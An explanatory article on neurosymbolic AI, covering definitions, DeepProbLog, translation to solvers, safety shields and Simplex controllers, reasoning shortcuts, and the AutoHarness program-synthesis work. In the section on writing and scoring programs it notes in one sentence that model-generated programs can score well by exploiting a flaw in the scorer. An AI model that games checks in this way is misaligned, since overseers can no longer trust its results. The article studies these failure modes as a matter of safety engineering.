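# Neurosymbolic AI and the safety case for deploying fixed code in place of a language model

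## What is a neurosymbolic system, and where can the learned part sit?

A neurosymbolic system combines a learned neural network with an explicit symbolic program, and both contribute to learning or to producing outputs. Researchers have built such systems since the late 1980s, mostly because the two parts tend to fail in different situations.

In one kind of neurosymbolic system, the neural network does all its work before the system goes into service. It writes a program, people and tools check it, and customers use only the checked program. Some engineers argue that this is safer than putting a language model in front of customers. To judge that argument, readers need to know what the system's parts are and which of them is running when something goes wrong.

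### The parts

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. Training repeatedly adjusts the parameters using examples until the network's outputs are close to the desired ones. Nobody writes down the rule that the network ends up applying. A language model is a neural network trained on text to predict what comes next, and it can produce an email or a page of code by repeating that prediction. Inference means running a trained model on an input to get an output. Every inference takes computing time. Developers usually let a language model pick each next word partly at random, so the same question can get two different answers.

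A symbolic program is code, rules or logic written in a language with defined meaning, and a person or a tool can read and analyse it. For example, a clerk reading the line "if the order is more than 30 days old, refuse" would apply the same rule as a machine running it. Most such programs are deterministic, meaning they always give the same output for the same input and starting state.

Build time is when people construct and check a system, and run time is when the system processes real inputs. A network is normally used at both, for training at build time and inference at run time, but it does not have to be.

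### Tax and dogs

Income tax is easy to code. The government publishes the bands and rates, and a programmer turns them into a page of arithmetic that gives the right answer to the penny for every income. When a rate changes, the programmer edits one number. A neural network could learn the same function from old tax bills, but only roughly, and nobody could point to where the rate is stored.

Recognising a dog in a photograph is the opposite case. The program's input is a grid of brightness values, and no one knows how to state in those terms what a whippet has in common with a half-hidden poodle. There are also far too many possible images to write a rule for each. *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic* (Belle and Marcus, 2026) gives the example of a black-and-white image only 16 pixels by 16. Each of its 256 pixels is on or off, so there are 2^256 possible images, a number with 78 digits. But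 a network trained on labelled photographs routinely recognises dogs.

*(Actual) Neurosymbolic AI*, a report by Hitzler, Shimizu and colleagues on a July 2025 seminar of 34 specialists, generalises the contrast. Networks excel at perception and statistical patterns, but they are harder to explain and do worse at learning from little data and reasoning under constraints. Symbolic systems offer transparency and formal guarantees but are often brittle when the input is noisy. Belle and Marcus add two reasons why logic alone stalled: nobody has a complete description of any real domain, and few statements about the world hold without exception. Their most important complaint about networks, for safety, is that a network computes a probability distribution over possible outputs, so an output that breaks a hard rule may be unlikely but still possible.

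The border between the two kinds of task is sometimes in an unexpected place. Chaudhuri's *Neurosymbolic Program Synthesis* gives the example of a classifier for the behaviour of laboratory mice. A learning method produced a program a few lines long that classifies two mice as sniffing each other if they are close together or, failing that, if their accelerations are similar. Its accuracy was 0.87, against 0.89 for a neural network. However, the program takes tracked distances and accelerations as input, so the perceptual work of extracting them from video had already been done.

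### A short history

Symbolic methods dominated at first. For the expert systems that companies bought in the 1980s, engineers interviewed specialists and wrote down their knowledge as IF-THEN rules. These systems learned nothing from data, so engineers had to write another rule by hand for each exception. The first serious attempts to combine rules with neural networks date from the late 1980s and the 1990s. One, the 1994 system KBANN, inserted logical rules into a neural network, trained the network, and then extracted revised rules from it.

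In the early 2010s neural networks far surpassed symbolic systems. Interest in hybrids of the two later returned. Scientific American reports that, by computer scientist Brandon Colelough's count, the number of papers on neurosymbolic AI rose sharply from around 2021. A language model can now write the symbolic part of a hybrid itself, such as a database query, a proof or a whole program.

In 2022, the computer scientist Henry Kautz published the best-known classification of these systems. It has six types, and its notation shows which part, neural or symbolic, feeds into or contains the other.

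| Kautz's label | How the parts fit together | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Symbolic-Neuro-Symbolic | Symbols go in, a network processes them, symbols come out | Machine translation |
| Symbolic[Neuro] | A symbolic system calls a network as a subroutine | A game-playing search that calls a network to score positions |
| Neuro\|Symbolic | A network's output feeds a symbolic stage | A network lists the objects in a picture and a program answers questions about them |
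| Neuro:Symbolic→Neuro | Symbolic rules shape the training of a network | A network that learns algebra from examples made by an algebra program |
| Neuro_{Symbolic} | A built-in symbolic scheme constrains the network's predictions | A classifier that can only predict labels from a fixed set of types |
| Neuro[Symbolic] | The network's own architecture contains reasoning steps | Networks with differentiable logic inside |

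Kautz's labels describe how the neural and symbolic parts of a system are connected, but mostly not when each part runs. In Neuro:Symbolic→Neuro, the symbolic part can be used only during training, leaving the network to run alone. There is no separate label for the reverse case, in which a network is used at build time and leaves a program to run alone. It would fall under Neuro|Symbolic, along with systems that run the network on every input, even though the two kinds of system differ greatly in what can go wrong in production.

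### The dispute over the word

*A survey of neurosymbolic artificial intelligence*, by Mättas, Järv and Tammet, covers work up to mid-2026 and sets a fairly strict two-part test for whether a system counts as neurosymbolic. First, the system must have an explicit symbolic representation with defined operations, such as logical rules, an executable program or a set of constraints. Second, those operations must constrain, check or otherwise take part directly in training or inference. A chatbot that looks up a web page before answering fails the test, and so does one that writes out its reasoning in English, since no tool can execute or check the English. The survey classifies such systems as "adjacent context" unless the model produces something like a query or a program that an explicit tool then runs or checks.

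*Defining neurosymbolic AI* (De Smet and De Raedt, 2025) gives an even stricter, formal definition, in which a neurosymbolic model has four ingredients: a logical language, a set of interpretations (the ways the world might be), a semantics that fixes the value of each formula in each interpretation, and a belief function with learned parameters. Inference is an integral over the interpretations the logic selects, each weighted by the belief that the learned function assigns to it. Under this definition, a system that never consults a learned belief function is not doing neurosymbolic inference.

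Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has argued for hybrids for 25 years, uses "neurosymbolic" far more widely. He applies it to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, whose source code leaked in 2026. In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, he bases this on a 3,167-line file at the centre of the code, much of which is one large IF-THEN conditional with 486 branch points, nested up to 12 levels deep. In the same post he applies the word to several Google DeepMind systems, including AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry, which prove theorems, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. He also applies it to Code Interpreter, the OpenAI feature that lets a chatbot run code.

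Some specialists define the term almost as broadly. Chiatti, Cochez and colleagues (2026), in *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI*, allow the symbolic component to be any computer program, and call ordinary industrial software implicitly neurosymbolic when hand-written "glue code" surrounds its learned parts. Artur d'Avila Garcez, who co-wrote that paper, had earlier described the subject in *Neurosymbolic AI* (2025) as an emerging field that could fix the unreliability of current AI. That description is hard to reconcile with the broad definition, because if glue code is enough, the field is not new and much of current AI is already neurosymbolic.

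The Dagstuhl group around Hitzler says that precise boundaries "remain contested" and leaves open whether a language model alone might qualify as neurosymbolic. Belle and Marcus note in a footnote that people dispute whether plugging in a Python interpreter counts in the same way as plugging in a logic solver, but they don't pursue the question.

The two usages overlap more than one might expect. AlphaProof is neurosymbolic under both, since the proof checker Lean verifies its proofs. A coding agent that writes a program, runs it and repairs it from the error messages probably also passes the test of Mättas and colleagues, but because of the program it writes, not the IF-THEN file that Marcus offers as proof. The usages differ in how much one may conclude from the label. Marcus concludes that Claude Code is better "because it is neurosymbolic" and not because of scaling, meaning ever larger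 models and more training. But practically every language model in commercial use, good or bad, sits inside a good deal of conventional code, so the presence of such code cannot explain why one product beats another. To show that the code makes Claude Code better, someone would have to run the same model with and without it, and Marcus's post reports no such comparison.

Safety arguments can go wrong in the same way. Under the wide usage, a system is neurosymbolic whether its symbolic part is a proof checker that rejects every invalid step or a loop that passes text between a model and a terminal. The checker gives assurance about the proofs it accepts, but the loop gives none about the text it passes. It is more useful to ask which parts run at deployment and which of them determines the output.

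### Four arrangements, and one cracked kettle

Suppose an online shop wants to automate the decision to grant a refund request, refuse it, or pass it to staff. Faulty goods qualify for a refund within a year of delivery. Customers who have changed their minds get 30 days. Anything over £200 goes to staff. Forty days after a £35 kettle arrived, a customer writes, "The lid was cracked and now it leaks, I'd like my money back." The customer should get a refund. To work that out, the system has to check 40 days and £35 against the shop's limits and recognise that the customer is reporting a fault.

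**A model alone.** The shop sends a language model the email, the order record and the written rules, and the model returns one word. A few lines of code pass the email in and return the answer unchanged. The model itself reads the email, counts the days and applies the rules, so if it wrongly returns "refuse", nobody can say with confidence which step failed. The shop can rewrite the instructions, but it can't be sure that will fix the error.

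**A model that calls symbolic tools.** The shop gives the model access to an order database and a date calculator. The model calls the calculator, gets back exactly 40, and continues. The arithmetic is now as good as the calculator's. But the model's output still determines whether to call the calculator, which dates to give it and what to do with the result, so the record can contain both a correct 40 and a wrong refusal. Code Interpreter belongs in this category. Claude Code does too, on the whole, despite its big conditional, because the model picks most of the next steps. Designers can couple the two parts more tightly so that the symbolic part can overrule the network.

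In **a symbolic program that calls a model**, fixed code is in control rather than the model. It receives the email, fetches the order and works out the 40 days. It then makes one bounded model call, which is a call for one narrow step whose trigger and output format the code sets in advance. Here the model identifies the reason the customer gives. The only permitted answers are "faulty", "changed mind" and "unclear", and the code sends anything else to staff. The model returns "faulty" and the code applies the rules. Brooker (2025) describes a similarly built checking service in which language models extract facts and rules from messy human language and a solver reasons over them precisely.

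The financial data company Bloomberg has used this arrangement to convert old build files, which contain the instructions for compiling software, into a newer format. According to *Hybrid LLM-Deterministic Pipelines for Enterprise-Scale Code Migration at Bloomberg* (2026), the model only extracts information from the old file, and fixed templates write the new one. A wrong result is therefore either an extraction error, which the engineers fix by tightening the prompt or the output format, or a template bug, which they fix for every repository at once. Errors in the refund program can be traced in the same way. If the program wrongly refuses the kettle owner a refund, either the model misread the email or a rule is wrong, and the log shows which.

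Bloomberg's engineers moved the boundary between the language model and the fixed code in both directions. When they switched from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Opus 4.6, they dropped some of the fixed preprocessing that had made up for the earlier model's mistakes. They also moved one classification step from the model to a lookup table. They kept every check deterministic, and they used a dedicated converter with no model in it for one class of build files.

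**A fixed program with no model.** That converter is an example of a fixed program, which is deployed code that makes no calls to a learned model and does not change until someone releases a new version. In the refund case, the shop gives a language model its rules and a few thousand old emails at build time, and the model, acting as the generator, writes a sorting program. Staff read and test the program, then deploy it without the model.

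The program still has to interpret the customer's email. It might search for words such as "cracked", "broken" and "leaks", in which case the kettle email matches, the dates and price pass, and the refund goes out. If a customer writes "there's a line across the lid and my worktop is wet", the program finds no match and, in a careful design, passes the email to staff. If a customer writes on day 40 that "it isn't cracked or anything, I just hate the colour", the program matches "cracked" and issues a refund that the rules do not allow. This is a silent failure, a wrong output with no error or warning. The shop could avoid this problem by replacing the email with a form and a drop-down list of reasons, so that the customer classifies the complaint instead of the program.

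Working systems of this kind exist. *Metadata-Driven AI* (2026) describes a design for data analysis in which a language model generates code once and the code then runs repeatedly without the model, partly so that the model never sees the data. The paper compares this design with Compiled AI, a system for business workflows in which each generated program must pass security analysis, syntax checks, trial execution and an output accuracy check before deployment. The idea predates code-writing chatbots. Chaudhuri's survey covers methods that learn fully symbolic control programs, which engineers can then verify with standard tools for proving properties of software.

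The fixed program is neurosymbolic only in how it is built. The build process meets even the test of Mättas and colleagues, since a network produces an executable program and explicit tools run and check it. At run time no network remains, so under De Smet and De Raedt's definition the deployed system does no neurosymbolic inference. Good results from hybrids that use a network and symbolic code together on every input are therefore not evidence about the fixed program. The shop has deployed ordinary software, which can have bugs like any other.

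## How do neural and symbolic parts work together when both run at deployment?

Most neurosymbolic systems keep their network running after deployment. The network might read an image, translate a request into logic or propose an action, and symbolic code then uses the result. Engineers can often prove that the symbolic code is correct, but how useful that proof is depends on where the network's output enters the code.

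### Adding two handwritten digits

Suppose a program has to add two handwritten digits, each in its own image. Addition doesn't have to be learned from data, but reading handwriting calls for a neural network. *DeepProbLog* (Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues, 2018) introduced a programming language that keeps these two tasks separate. The addition program has two lines. One links the word "digit" to a network that classifies images. The other is the logical rule that Z is the sum of images X and Y if X shows the digit N1, Y shows the digit N2, and Z = N1 + N2.

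For each image the network outputs ten probabilities, one for each digit from 0 to 9. The program doesn't settle on the likeliest reading of each image. It takes every pair of digits that would produce a given sum, multiplies their probabilities, and adds up the products:

P(sum = s) = Σ p₁(a) · p₂(b), over all pairs with a + b = s

Here p₁(a) is the network's probability that the first image shows the digit a, and p₂(b) is its probability that the second shows b. Suppose the network gives the first image 0.8 for a 3 and 0.2 for a 5, and the second image 0.7 for a 5 and 0.3 for a 3. Both 3 + 5 and 5 + 3 make 8, so P(8) = 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62. The other possible sums are 6, with probability 0.24, and 10, with probability 0.14, so the program outputs 8.

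*Neural Probabilistic Logic Programming in DeepProbLog* (2019) describes how the software computes its answer. The software first writes out only the instances of the rule that could affect the answer. For example, if the question is whether the sum is 1, it drops every digit above 1. It then runs the network on the images, inserts the probabilities, and compiles the result into a circuit of additions and multiplications. Training uses the same circuit.

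The training examples are pairs of images labelled only with the sum of their digits. If the label on the pair above is 8, training should raise P(8) from 0.62 towards 1. According to the formula, a small increase in p₁(3) raises P(8) by 0.7 times that amount, because p₂(5) is 0.7. The same increase in p₁(5) raises it by only 0.3 times that amount. The ten probabilities for an image must add up to 1, so training shifts the first image's probability towards 3 and away from 5. By the same calculation, it shifts the second image's probability towards 5. Training makes these shifts by adjusting the network's parameters, using backpropagation, the standard method for working out how each parameter affects a network's output.

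A single sum usually doesn't identify the two digits, since 8 could be 3 + 5 or 2 + 6. But a pair labelled 0 must be two zeros, and a pair labelled 18 must be two nines. Once the network recognises zeros, it can learn what a 4 looks like from a pair labelled 4 that contains a zero. With enough pairs, the network learns to read individual digits even though only their sums were labelled. Manhaeve and colleagues point out that the system can then add numbers of several digits with no further training.

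DeepProbLog assigns a probability of exactly zero to any answer that contradicts its rules, as Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025) explain in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*. This safety guarantee depends on applying the rules at run time. A related method, the semantic loss, uses the rules only in training, where it penalises the network for breaking them. The resulting network needs less compute to run, but it can output an invalid answer, especially on inputs unlike its training data.

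The guarantee takes computing time. Two images have 100 possible pairs of readings, but twenty images have 10^20 combinations. The compiled circuit often avoids going through them one by one, though not in the worst case. *Neuro-Symbolic Frameworks* (Sinha, Premsri and colleagues, 2026) compares DeepProbLog with Scallop, a similar language that can keep only the most probable combinations, which makes it faster but its probabilities approximate.

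The more serious weakness for safety is that the rule covers only the arithmetic. If the network misreads a 3 as an 8 with high confidence, DeepProbLog will add the 8 correctly and return the wrong sum.

### Translating a problem for a solver

Language models' mistakes build up over long chains of reasoning. If a model gets each step right 99% of the time, and the errors are independent, it gets a 50-step chain right only about 60% of the time. One response is to have the model only translate the problem from English into a formal language, and have a conventional solver work out the answer. *Neuro-Symbolic Artificial Intelligence* (Yang, Shao and colleagues, 2025) surveys systems of this kind. Logic-LM and LINC, two of the earlier ones, use logic solvers.

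LLM+P does the same for planning. Its formal language, PDDL, describes a planning problem by listing the objects, the starting state, the goal and the available actions, along with what must be true before each action and what it changes. The planner Fast Downward then searches for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal.

A planner of this kind is sound, which means that any plan it returns reaches the goal, using only permitted actions, in the world that the PDDL file describes. The weak point is the file, which may not match what the user meant. Suppose a warehouse manager writes "never stack the acid above the food", and the model translates this as a ban on the acid being "on" the food, which in the file means resting directly on it. The planner could then put an empty crate on the food and the acid on the crate. A program that checks plans against the file would accept this plan,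 even though leaking acid would still drip onto the food.

Some translation errors are easy to catch. If the model writes invalid PDDL, the planner stops with an error message, and the model can try again. But if the model writes "on" for "above", the planner reports no error to trigger a retry, because the file is valid PDDL with the wrong meaning. So a system that retries until the planner accepts the file may look very reliable while its remaining errors are all silent failures.

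Yang and colleagues list the consistency and efficiency of the translation among the main open challenges. Consistency is also a problem when the model writes an ordinary program instead of a logical formula. In Chain of Code, an interpreter runs the lines it can and the language model guesses the results of the others, so even the execution of those lines isn't guaranteed to be correct. Marconato and colleagues report a 2025 finding by Stein and colleagues that language models, when prompted to produce both the concepts and the program for a task, sometimes invent concepts that don't mean what their names suggest and still score well.

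Engineers can reduce the problem by writing the stable part of the file themselves. If an engineer defines "above" once and checks the definition, the model only has to fill in which crates are where and what the manager wants moved. The model can still get these details wrong, but there is much less to check.

### Blocking unsafe actions

In reinforcement learning, a network learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Engineers can put symbolic code between the network and the machine it controls. One example is a shield, which Mättas and colleagues define as a run-time filter that blocks disallowed actions.

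For example, a network might be driving a warehouse cart towards a wall at 4 metres per second. The brakes slow the cart by 2 metres per second every second, so it needs 4 metres to stop. The network picks a new action every half second, and it proposes to hold the speed. If the wall is 7 metres away, the cart will be 5 metres from it half a second later and can still stop, so the shield lets the action through. If the wall is 5.5 metres away, the cart would have only 3.5 metres left in which to stop, so the shield blocks the action and brakes instead.

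The shield has to keep the cart out of every state from which hitting the wall is unavoidable. If it blocked only the actions that lead straight to a collision, it would step in too late for braking to help. Engineers find these states by working backwards. They list the states the machine can be in and, for each action, the states that might follow. They cross out the accidents, then every state in which every available action might lead to a crossed-out state, and repeat this second step until nothing changes. In every state that remains, at least one action is safe, and the shield allows only the safe ones. The shield can also run during training, when the network tries out actions more or less at random.

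The Simplex design comes from control engineering and needs less information. An unverified complex controller, such as a neural network, normally drives the machine, while a simple controller that engineers trust stands by. The engineers prove that from a certain set of states the trusted controller can always keep the machine safe, and a switch gives it control before the machine leaves that set. For the cart, the trusted controller might only brake, and the safe set would be all combinations of speed and distance from which braking stops the cart in time.

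To build a shield, engineers need to know how each action could affect safety in each state. The rules of a board game provide this information, and in a system called AutoHarness a language model writes the move checker. The effects of actions on a warehouse floor are harder to predict. For Simplex, engineers need a proof about one simple controller and a limit on how far the machine can get, under any command, before the switch next checks it. Simplex is therefore more practical for machines that are hard to model, provided that a trusted controller exists. A cart's fallback controller can stop the cart and wait for help, but an aircraft's has to keep it flying.

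Neither design requires anyone to understand the network. Chaudhuri describes a way of proving safety for controllers in which a short symbolic test chooses between a symbolic controller and a network. For the proof, engineers replace the network with an arbitrary choice, as if it might output anything. If a verification tool shows that the resulting program is safe for every possible choice, the real system is safe as well. This is a big practical advantage, because tools that analyse networks directly have so far worked only on fairly small ones.

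The engineers do have to model the environment correctly. Suppose the floor is wet and the brakes work only half as well. The cart now needs 8 metres to stop from 4 metres per second. The shield still uses 4 metres in its calculation, so it lets the cart hold its speed with the wall 7 metres away, and the cart crashes. Engineers can guard against this by assuming weaker brakes, but then the cart will also move slowly when the floor is dry.

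### Right answers from wrong readings

A wrong reading often still leads to a right answer, so testing the answers can fail to expose it. A network can even learn to misread its inputs in a way that lets the rules produce the right answer, which researchers call a reasoning shortcut.

The simplest example uses XOR, a logical operation on two bits that gives 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they are the same. Suppose a network reads each bit from a handwritten image, a fixed rule computes the XOR, and the training data give only the final answer. Nothing in the data stops the network from reading every 0 as a 1 and every 1 as a 0. If two bits differ, they still differ after the swap. But if engineers later reuse the same network with a rule for AND, which gives 1 only if both bits are 1, the system fails:

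| True bits | Network's reading | True XOR | Computed XOR | True AND | Computed AND |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | **1** |
| 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | **0** |

The XOR column is right in every row. The AND column is wrong whenever the two bits are the same.

More data would not help, since the table already contains every possible case. A network that reads one bit at a time, and always reads a given symbol the same way, has four options: it can read both symbols correctly, swap them, read everything as 0, or read everything as 1. The last two make every XOR come out as 0, so training eliminates them. The correct and swapped readings fit the data equally well, so training may produce either.

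Addition is better at ruling out misreadings. If a single network reads each digit separately, the sum of two identical digits identifies the digit, because 0 + 0, 1 + 1 and so on up to 9 + 9 are all different. But the training data must contain enough of the right pairs. Marconato and colleagues give an example with only two training sums, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. A network that reads 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4 gets both sums right. Adding 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8 to the training data leaves only the correct reading.

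They also describe a more dangerous case. A car has to stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. A network that confuses pedestrians with red lights always stops when it should, so its driving record is perfect. Engineers then reuse the network in an ambulance, with an extra rule that it may cross red lights in an emergency. When the ambulance is carrying a patient, it mistakes pedestrians for red lights and drives at them.

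*Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) describes a cruder shortcut, in which a network satisfies a rule of the form "if P, then Q" by never outputting P. For example, a network trained to respect "if there is a pedestrian, brake" could comply perfectly by never detecting a pedestrian. The risk is greatest when the rules provide most of the training signal and there are few labelled examples to correct the network's errors.

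Marconato and colleagues largely accept that a shortcut does no harm if the system sticks to the task it was trained on and people want only accurate answers that obey the rules. But people often also want to reuse parts of a neurosymbolic system and find out why something went wrong. When the car with the shortcut stops for a pedestrian, its log records a red light, so an investigator who trusted the log would look for the fault in the wrong place.

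### How common are shortcuts?

Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, measured this for DeepProbLog, the semantic loss and Logic Tensor Networks, which scores how closely an output satisfies the rules. The tasks were XOR on three bits and the addition of two handwritten digits, and the training data included every combination of inputs. For each method and task, they trained networks until 30 fitted the answers almost perfectly, then checked what those 30 had learned.

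On XOR, all the networks learned a shortcut, even though they received the bits directly rather than as handwriting. On addition, 96.7% of the networks trained with DeepProbLog learned one, as did 82.9% with the semantic loss and 100% with Logic Tensor Networks. When the researchers forced the networks to process each bit or digit separately, none learned a shortcut on either task.

That solves the problem only for some tasks. If one reader handles all the bits, swapping 0 and 1 in three bits changes whether the number of 1s is odd or even, so the answers are wrong and training eliminates the swap. With two bits, the answers stay correct, so training doesn't eliminate the swap, as the table shows.

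Separate processing is also not enough if the training data are patchy. In another experiment, all the networks processed the digits separately, but the researchers trained them on only 16 of the 100 possible pairs of digits, eight with two even digits and eight with two odd ones. Their F1 scores, which penalise both false alarms and misses, were between 85 and 99 out of 100 on the sums but less than 1 on the digits. Guessing at random would have scored about 10 on the digits, so these networks had learned to misread them consistently.

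The researchers then tried several remedies on the same data. They labelled digits directly, they added an entropy term that rewards the network for using all the digits about equally often, and they made the network reconstruct each image from its reading, which discourages it from lumping different digits together. These were the scores on the digits:

| Training | DeepProbLog | Semantic loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
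|---|---|---|---|
| Sums only | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| With digit labels | 0.1 | 21.5 | 0.2 |
| With the entropy term | 0.1 | 0.1 | 53.9 |
| With reconstruction | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| With labels and entropy | 88.0 | 41.5 | 98.6 |
| With all three | 96.2 | 47.2 | 98.5 |

No remedy worked on its own for any method, and no combination in the table worked for the semantic loss. Adding a second task was more effective. In a separate test with three pairs of images, networks that learned addition alone scored about zero on the digits, while those that learned addition and multiplication together scored over 98 with all three methods. The second rule eliminates misreadings that the first allows, just as training on XOR and AND together would eliminate the swap. The difficulty is finding a second task that uses the same concepts and collecting labels for it.

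The same paper also tested DeepProbLog on frames from real driving. The network had to read 21 yes-or-no facts from each scene, such as whether the road was clear, and the rules turned them into permitted actions. Without labels for the facts, the system scored 71.4 on the actions and 39.4 on the facts. With labels, the fact score rose to 60.5, but the action score fell to 68.2. Anyone choosing between the two systems by testing only their final outputs would therefore pick the one that was worse at reading the scene.

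All of these networks learned their concepts from scratch, mostly without labels. A modern system would often start from a large pretrained model, already trained on many captioned pictures of pedestrians and traffic lights. Marconato and colleagues expect this to help, though they cite recent findings that such models still get some basic visual concepts wrong. It is still an open question whether large pretrained models have reasoning shortcuts of their own. In the refund program that makes one bounded model call, the language model has learned what "faulty" means before the shop uses it, so it seems unlikely to swap "faulty" and "changed mind" systematically, though it could still misread individual requests.

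### Finding and removing shortcuts

Since testing the final answers doesn't reveal a shortcut, engineers can begin by checking the rules before they train anything. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) presents a procedure that searches for every misreading a set of rules would allow. It also shows that checking whether any two concepts could swap places unnoticed, as 0 and 1 can in XOR, isn't enough. Even if no pair can, three or more concepts might still rotate unnoticed, each taking the place of the next and the last taking the place of the first. When the procedure finds a shortcut, it can add rules until none is left.

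Adding rules isn't always possible. For example, making the rule for addition stricter would turn it into a different rule. Engineers can instead label the intermediate readings, but this takes a lot of work, and in the worst case ruling out every shortcut requires labels for every combination of concepts. *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) proposes a version that needs fewer labels. Engineers label a few examples of each concept, and the network classifies a new input by which examples it most resembles. This works if the network represents inputs that share a concept in similar ways.

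That condition is easier to meet with handwritten digits than with street scenes. Marconato and colleagues, in a comparison of remedies, list four that researchers have tried on the driving data, including full labelling and the method based on examples. None of the four removed all the shortcuts.

If a shortcut can't be removed, engineers can try to find out which of the network's interpretations may be wrong. One method, bears, trains a small group of networks, usually five to ten, to interpret the inputs differently while still getting the answers right. If they all identify green lights the same way, the rules and data are probably enough to determine that concept. If some confuse pedestrians with red lights and others don't, the system should report low confidence in both concepts. Fixed code could then slow the car down or request human help. An ordinary neurosymbolic network gives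 no such warning because it tends to be highly confident even in concepts it has learned wrongly.

### What a proof about the rules covers

Engineers may want to prove that a car always stops when there is a pedestrian on the road. To check this, a verification tool needs a definition of "pedestrian", and the only one available is usually a trained network. If that network has learned the wrong concept, the tool can produce a valid proof that the car stops whenever the network outputs "pedestrian", which is not the property the engineers wanted to prove.

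The controllers that Chaudhuri describes can also have this problem, even though their proof holds whatever action the network chooses. A symbolic test decides whether each action is allowed, but the test needs the distance to the wall. Suppose a second network estimates that distance from a camera image and outputs 9 metres when the wall is 5 metres away. The test allows the cart to hold its speed, and half a second later the cart needs 4 metres to stop and has only 3. The proof is still correct, but it shows only that the cart is safe if the distance is correct, and showing that the distance is correct would require evidence about the second network.

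## How can a model produce the program that replaces it?

Engineers have two main ways of using a model to produce a fixed program. They can have a language model write candidate programs, run each one to see how well it works, and have the model revise the best. Or they can train a network to do the task and then extract a program that behaves like the network.

### Writing, scoring and revising

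The first method needs a scorer, which is code that runs a candidate program and gives it a mark. For the refund program, the scorer could run each candidate on a few thousand old emails and count how often its decision matches the one staff made. The language model then gets the program back, along with some of the emails the program got wrong, and writes a new version. This repeats until a program scores highly enough or the budget runs out.

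The language model doesn't have to be reliable as long as the scorer reliably throws out its bad drafts. If none of the old emails mention late delivery, the score doesn't measure how the program handles such complaints, so a bad draft can pass. Some programs also score well only because they exploit a flaw in the scorer.

### AutoHarness: learning the rules of a game

Games suit this method because the game software already checks whether each move is legal. *AutoHarness* (Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, aimed to stop language models from making illegal moves. In one chess competition, illegal moves accounted for 78% of the losses of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a small Google model. The researchers had this model write its own harness, the code that connects a language model to its task.

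The researchers used 145 one-player and two-player games from a collection called TextArena, ranging from Sudoku to chess, and left out nine games played in free-form text. Some of the games normally display a list of legal moves, which the researchers removed so that the code couldn't copy it.

For each game, the model writes two Python functions. propose_action takes the board and returns a move, and is_legal_action takes the board and a move and returns whether the move is legal. Each revision becomes a branch of the program it came from, so the search builds a tree of candidates and has to pick which one to revise next. Always picking the best one would be risky, because a program that gets 90% of its moves right may have a structure that makes the last 10% very hard to fix.

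Lou and colleagues pick with a rule that Tang and colleagues published in 2024 under the name REx. As *Make Every Expansion Count* (2026) describes it, REx uses Thompson sampling, a standard way of balancing promising options against neglected ones. For every program in the tree, the search draws a random number between 0 and 1 from this distribution, then revises the program with the highest draw:

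Beta(1 + C·h, 1 + C·(1 − h) + N)

Here h is the program's score, N is the number of times the search has already revised it, and C is the weight given to the score. Lou and colleagues set C to 1, which makes the average draw (1 + h)/(3 + N). The average draw is 0.63 for a new program that scores 0.9 and 0.47 for one that scores 0.4, so the search usually picks the better one. If five revisions of the better program bring no improvement, its average draw falls to 0.24, and the search will probably try the weaker program instead.

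To score a program, the search runs it in ten copies of the game at once, for up to 1,000 moves. A run stops when the program makes an illegal move or crashes. A step called the critic gathers the error messages from up to five failures, and the language model rewrites the code to fix the errors. The failures also show which functions to revise. Suppose a chess program moves a knight in a straight line. If is_legal_action approved the move, the model revises both is_legal_action and propose_action. If is_legal_action rejected it, the check was right, so the model revises only propose_action.

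At this stage the score is the share of moves that are legal, and the search stops at 100%. In the 32 games the researchers later used for full matches, the search took 14.5 rounds on average. Chess took 64 rounds, and several simple games took one. The researchers then tested the code for all 145 games on ten new runs of 1,000 moves each, and every move was legal.

In most of their matches, the language model still proposed each move, is_legal_action checked it, and the model tried again if the check failed. With this help, Gemini 2.5 Flash won 56% of its two-player games against the much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro and lost 38%. However, some illegal moves still got through in seven of the 16 one-player games that the researchers evaluated. The Fifteen Puzzle, in which the player slides numbered tiles into order, had the lowest share of legal moves, at 96.6%. Illegal moves probably got through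 because the earlier test used moves that the code itself had proposed, whereas in a match the language model proposes kinds of moves that the test didn't cover.

### Taking the model out of play

Lou and colleagues also had the model write programs that choose every move themselves, with no language model at run time. For this they changed the score to take account of how well the program plays:

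H = 0 if the program makes an illegal move, and H = 0.5 + 0.5r otherwise

The reward r is the game's result, a number from 0 to 1 that is given only at the end. A program that plays legally but earns no reward scores 0.5, and one that earns 60% of the possible reward scores 0.8. A program that makes an illegal move scores 0 however well it played, so any legal program ranks above any illegal one.

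The researchers ran this search on 16 one-player games, for up to 256 rounds each. The resulting programs made no illegal moves in the evaluation and earned a mean reward of 0.870. GPT-5.2-High, an OpenAI model set to reason at length, earned 0.844, and Gemini 2.5 Pro earned 0.707. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which wrote the programs, earned 0.673 when it played the games directly. Running the two tested versions of GPT-5.2 cost about $640, while running the programs cost almost nothing, excluding the cost of writing them.

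The averages hide a mixed result. Against GPT-5.2-High, the programs won three games, lost five and tied eight. These are the eight games in which the rewards differed:

| Game | Program | GPT-5.2-High |
|---|---|---|
| Peg Jump | 1.000 | 0.429 |
| Fifteen Puzzle | 0.597 | 0.183 |
| 2048 | 0.912 | 0.745 |
| Sokoban | 0.850 | 0.867 |
| Secretary | 0.750 | 0.800 |
| Minesweeper | 0.940 | 1.000 |
| Blackjack | 0.410 | 0.480 |
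| Bandit | 0.459 | 1.000 |

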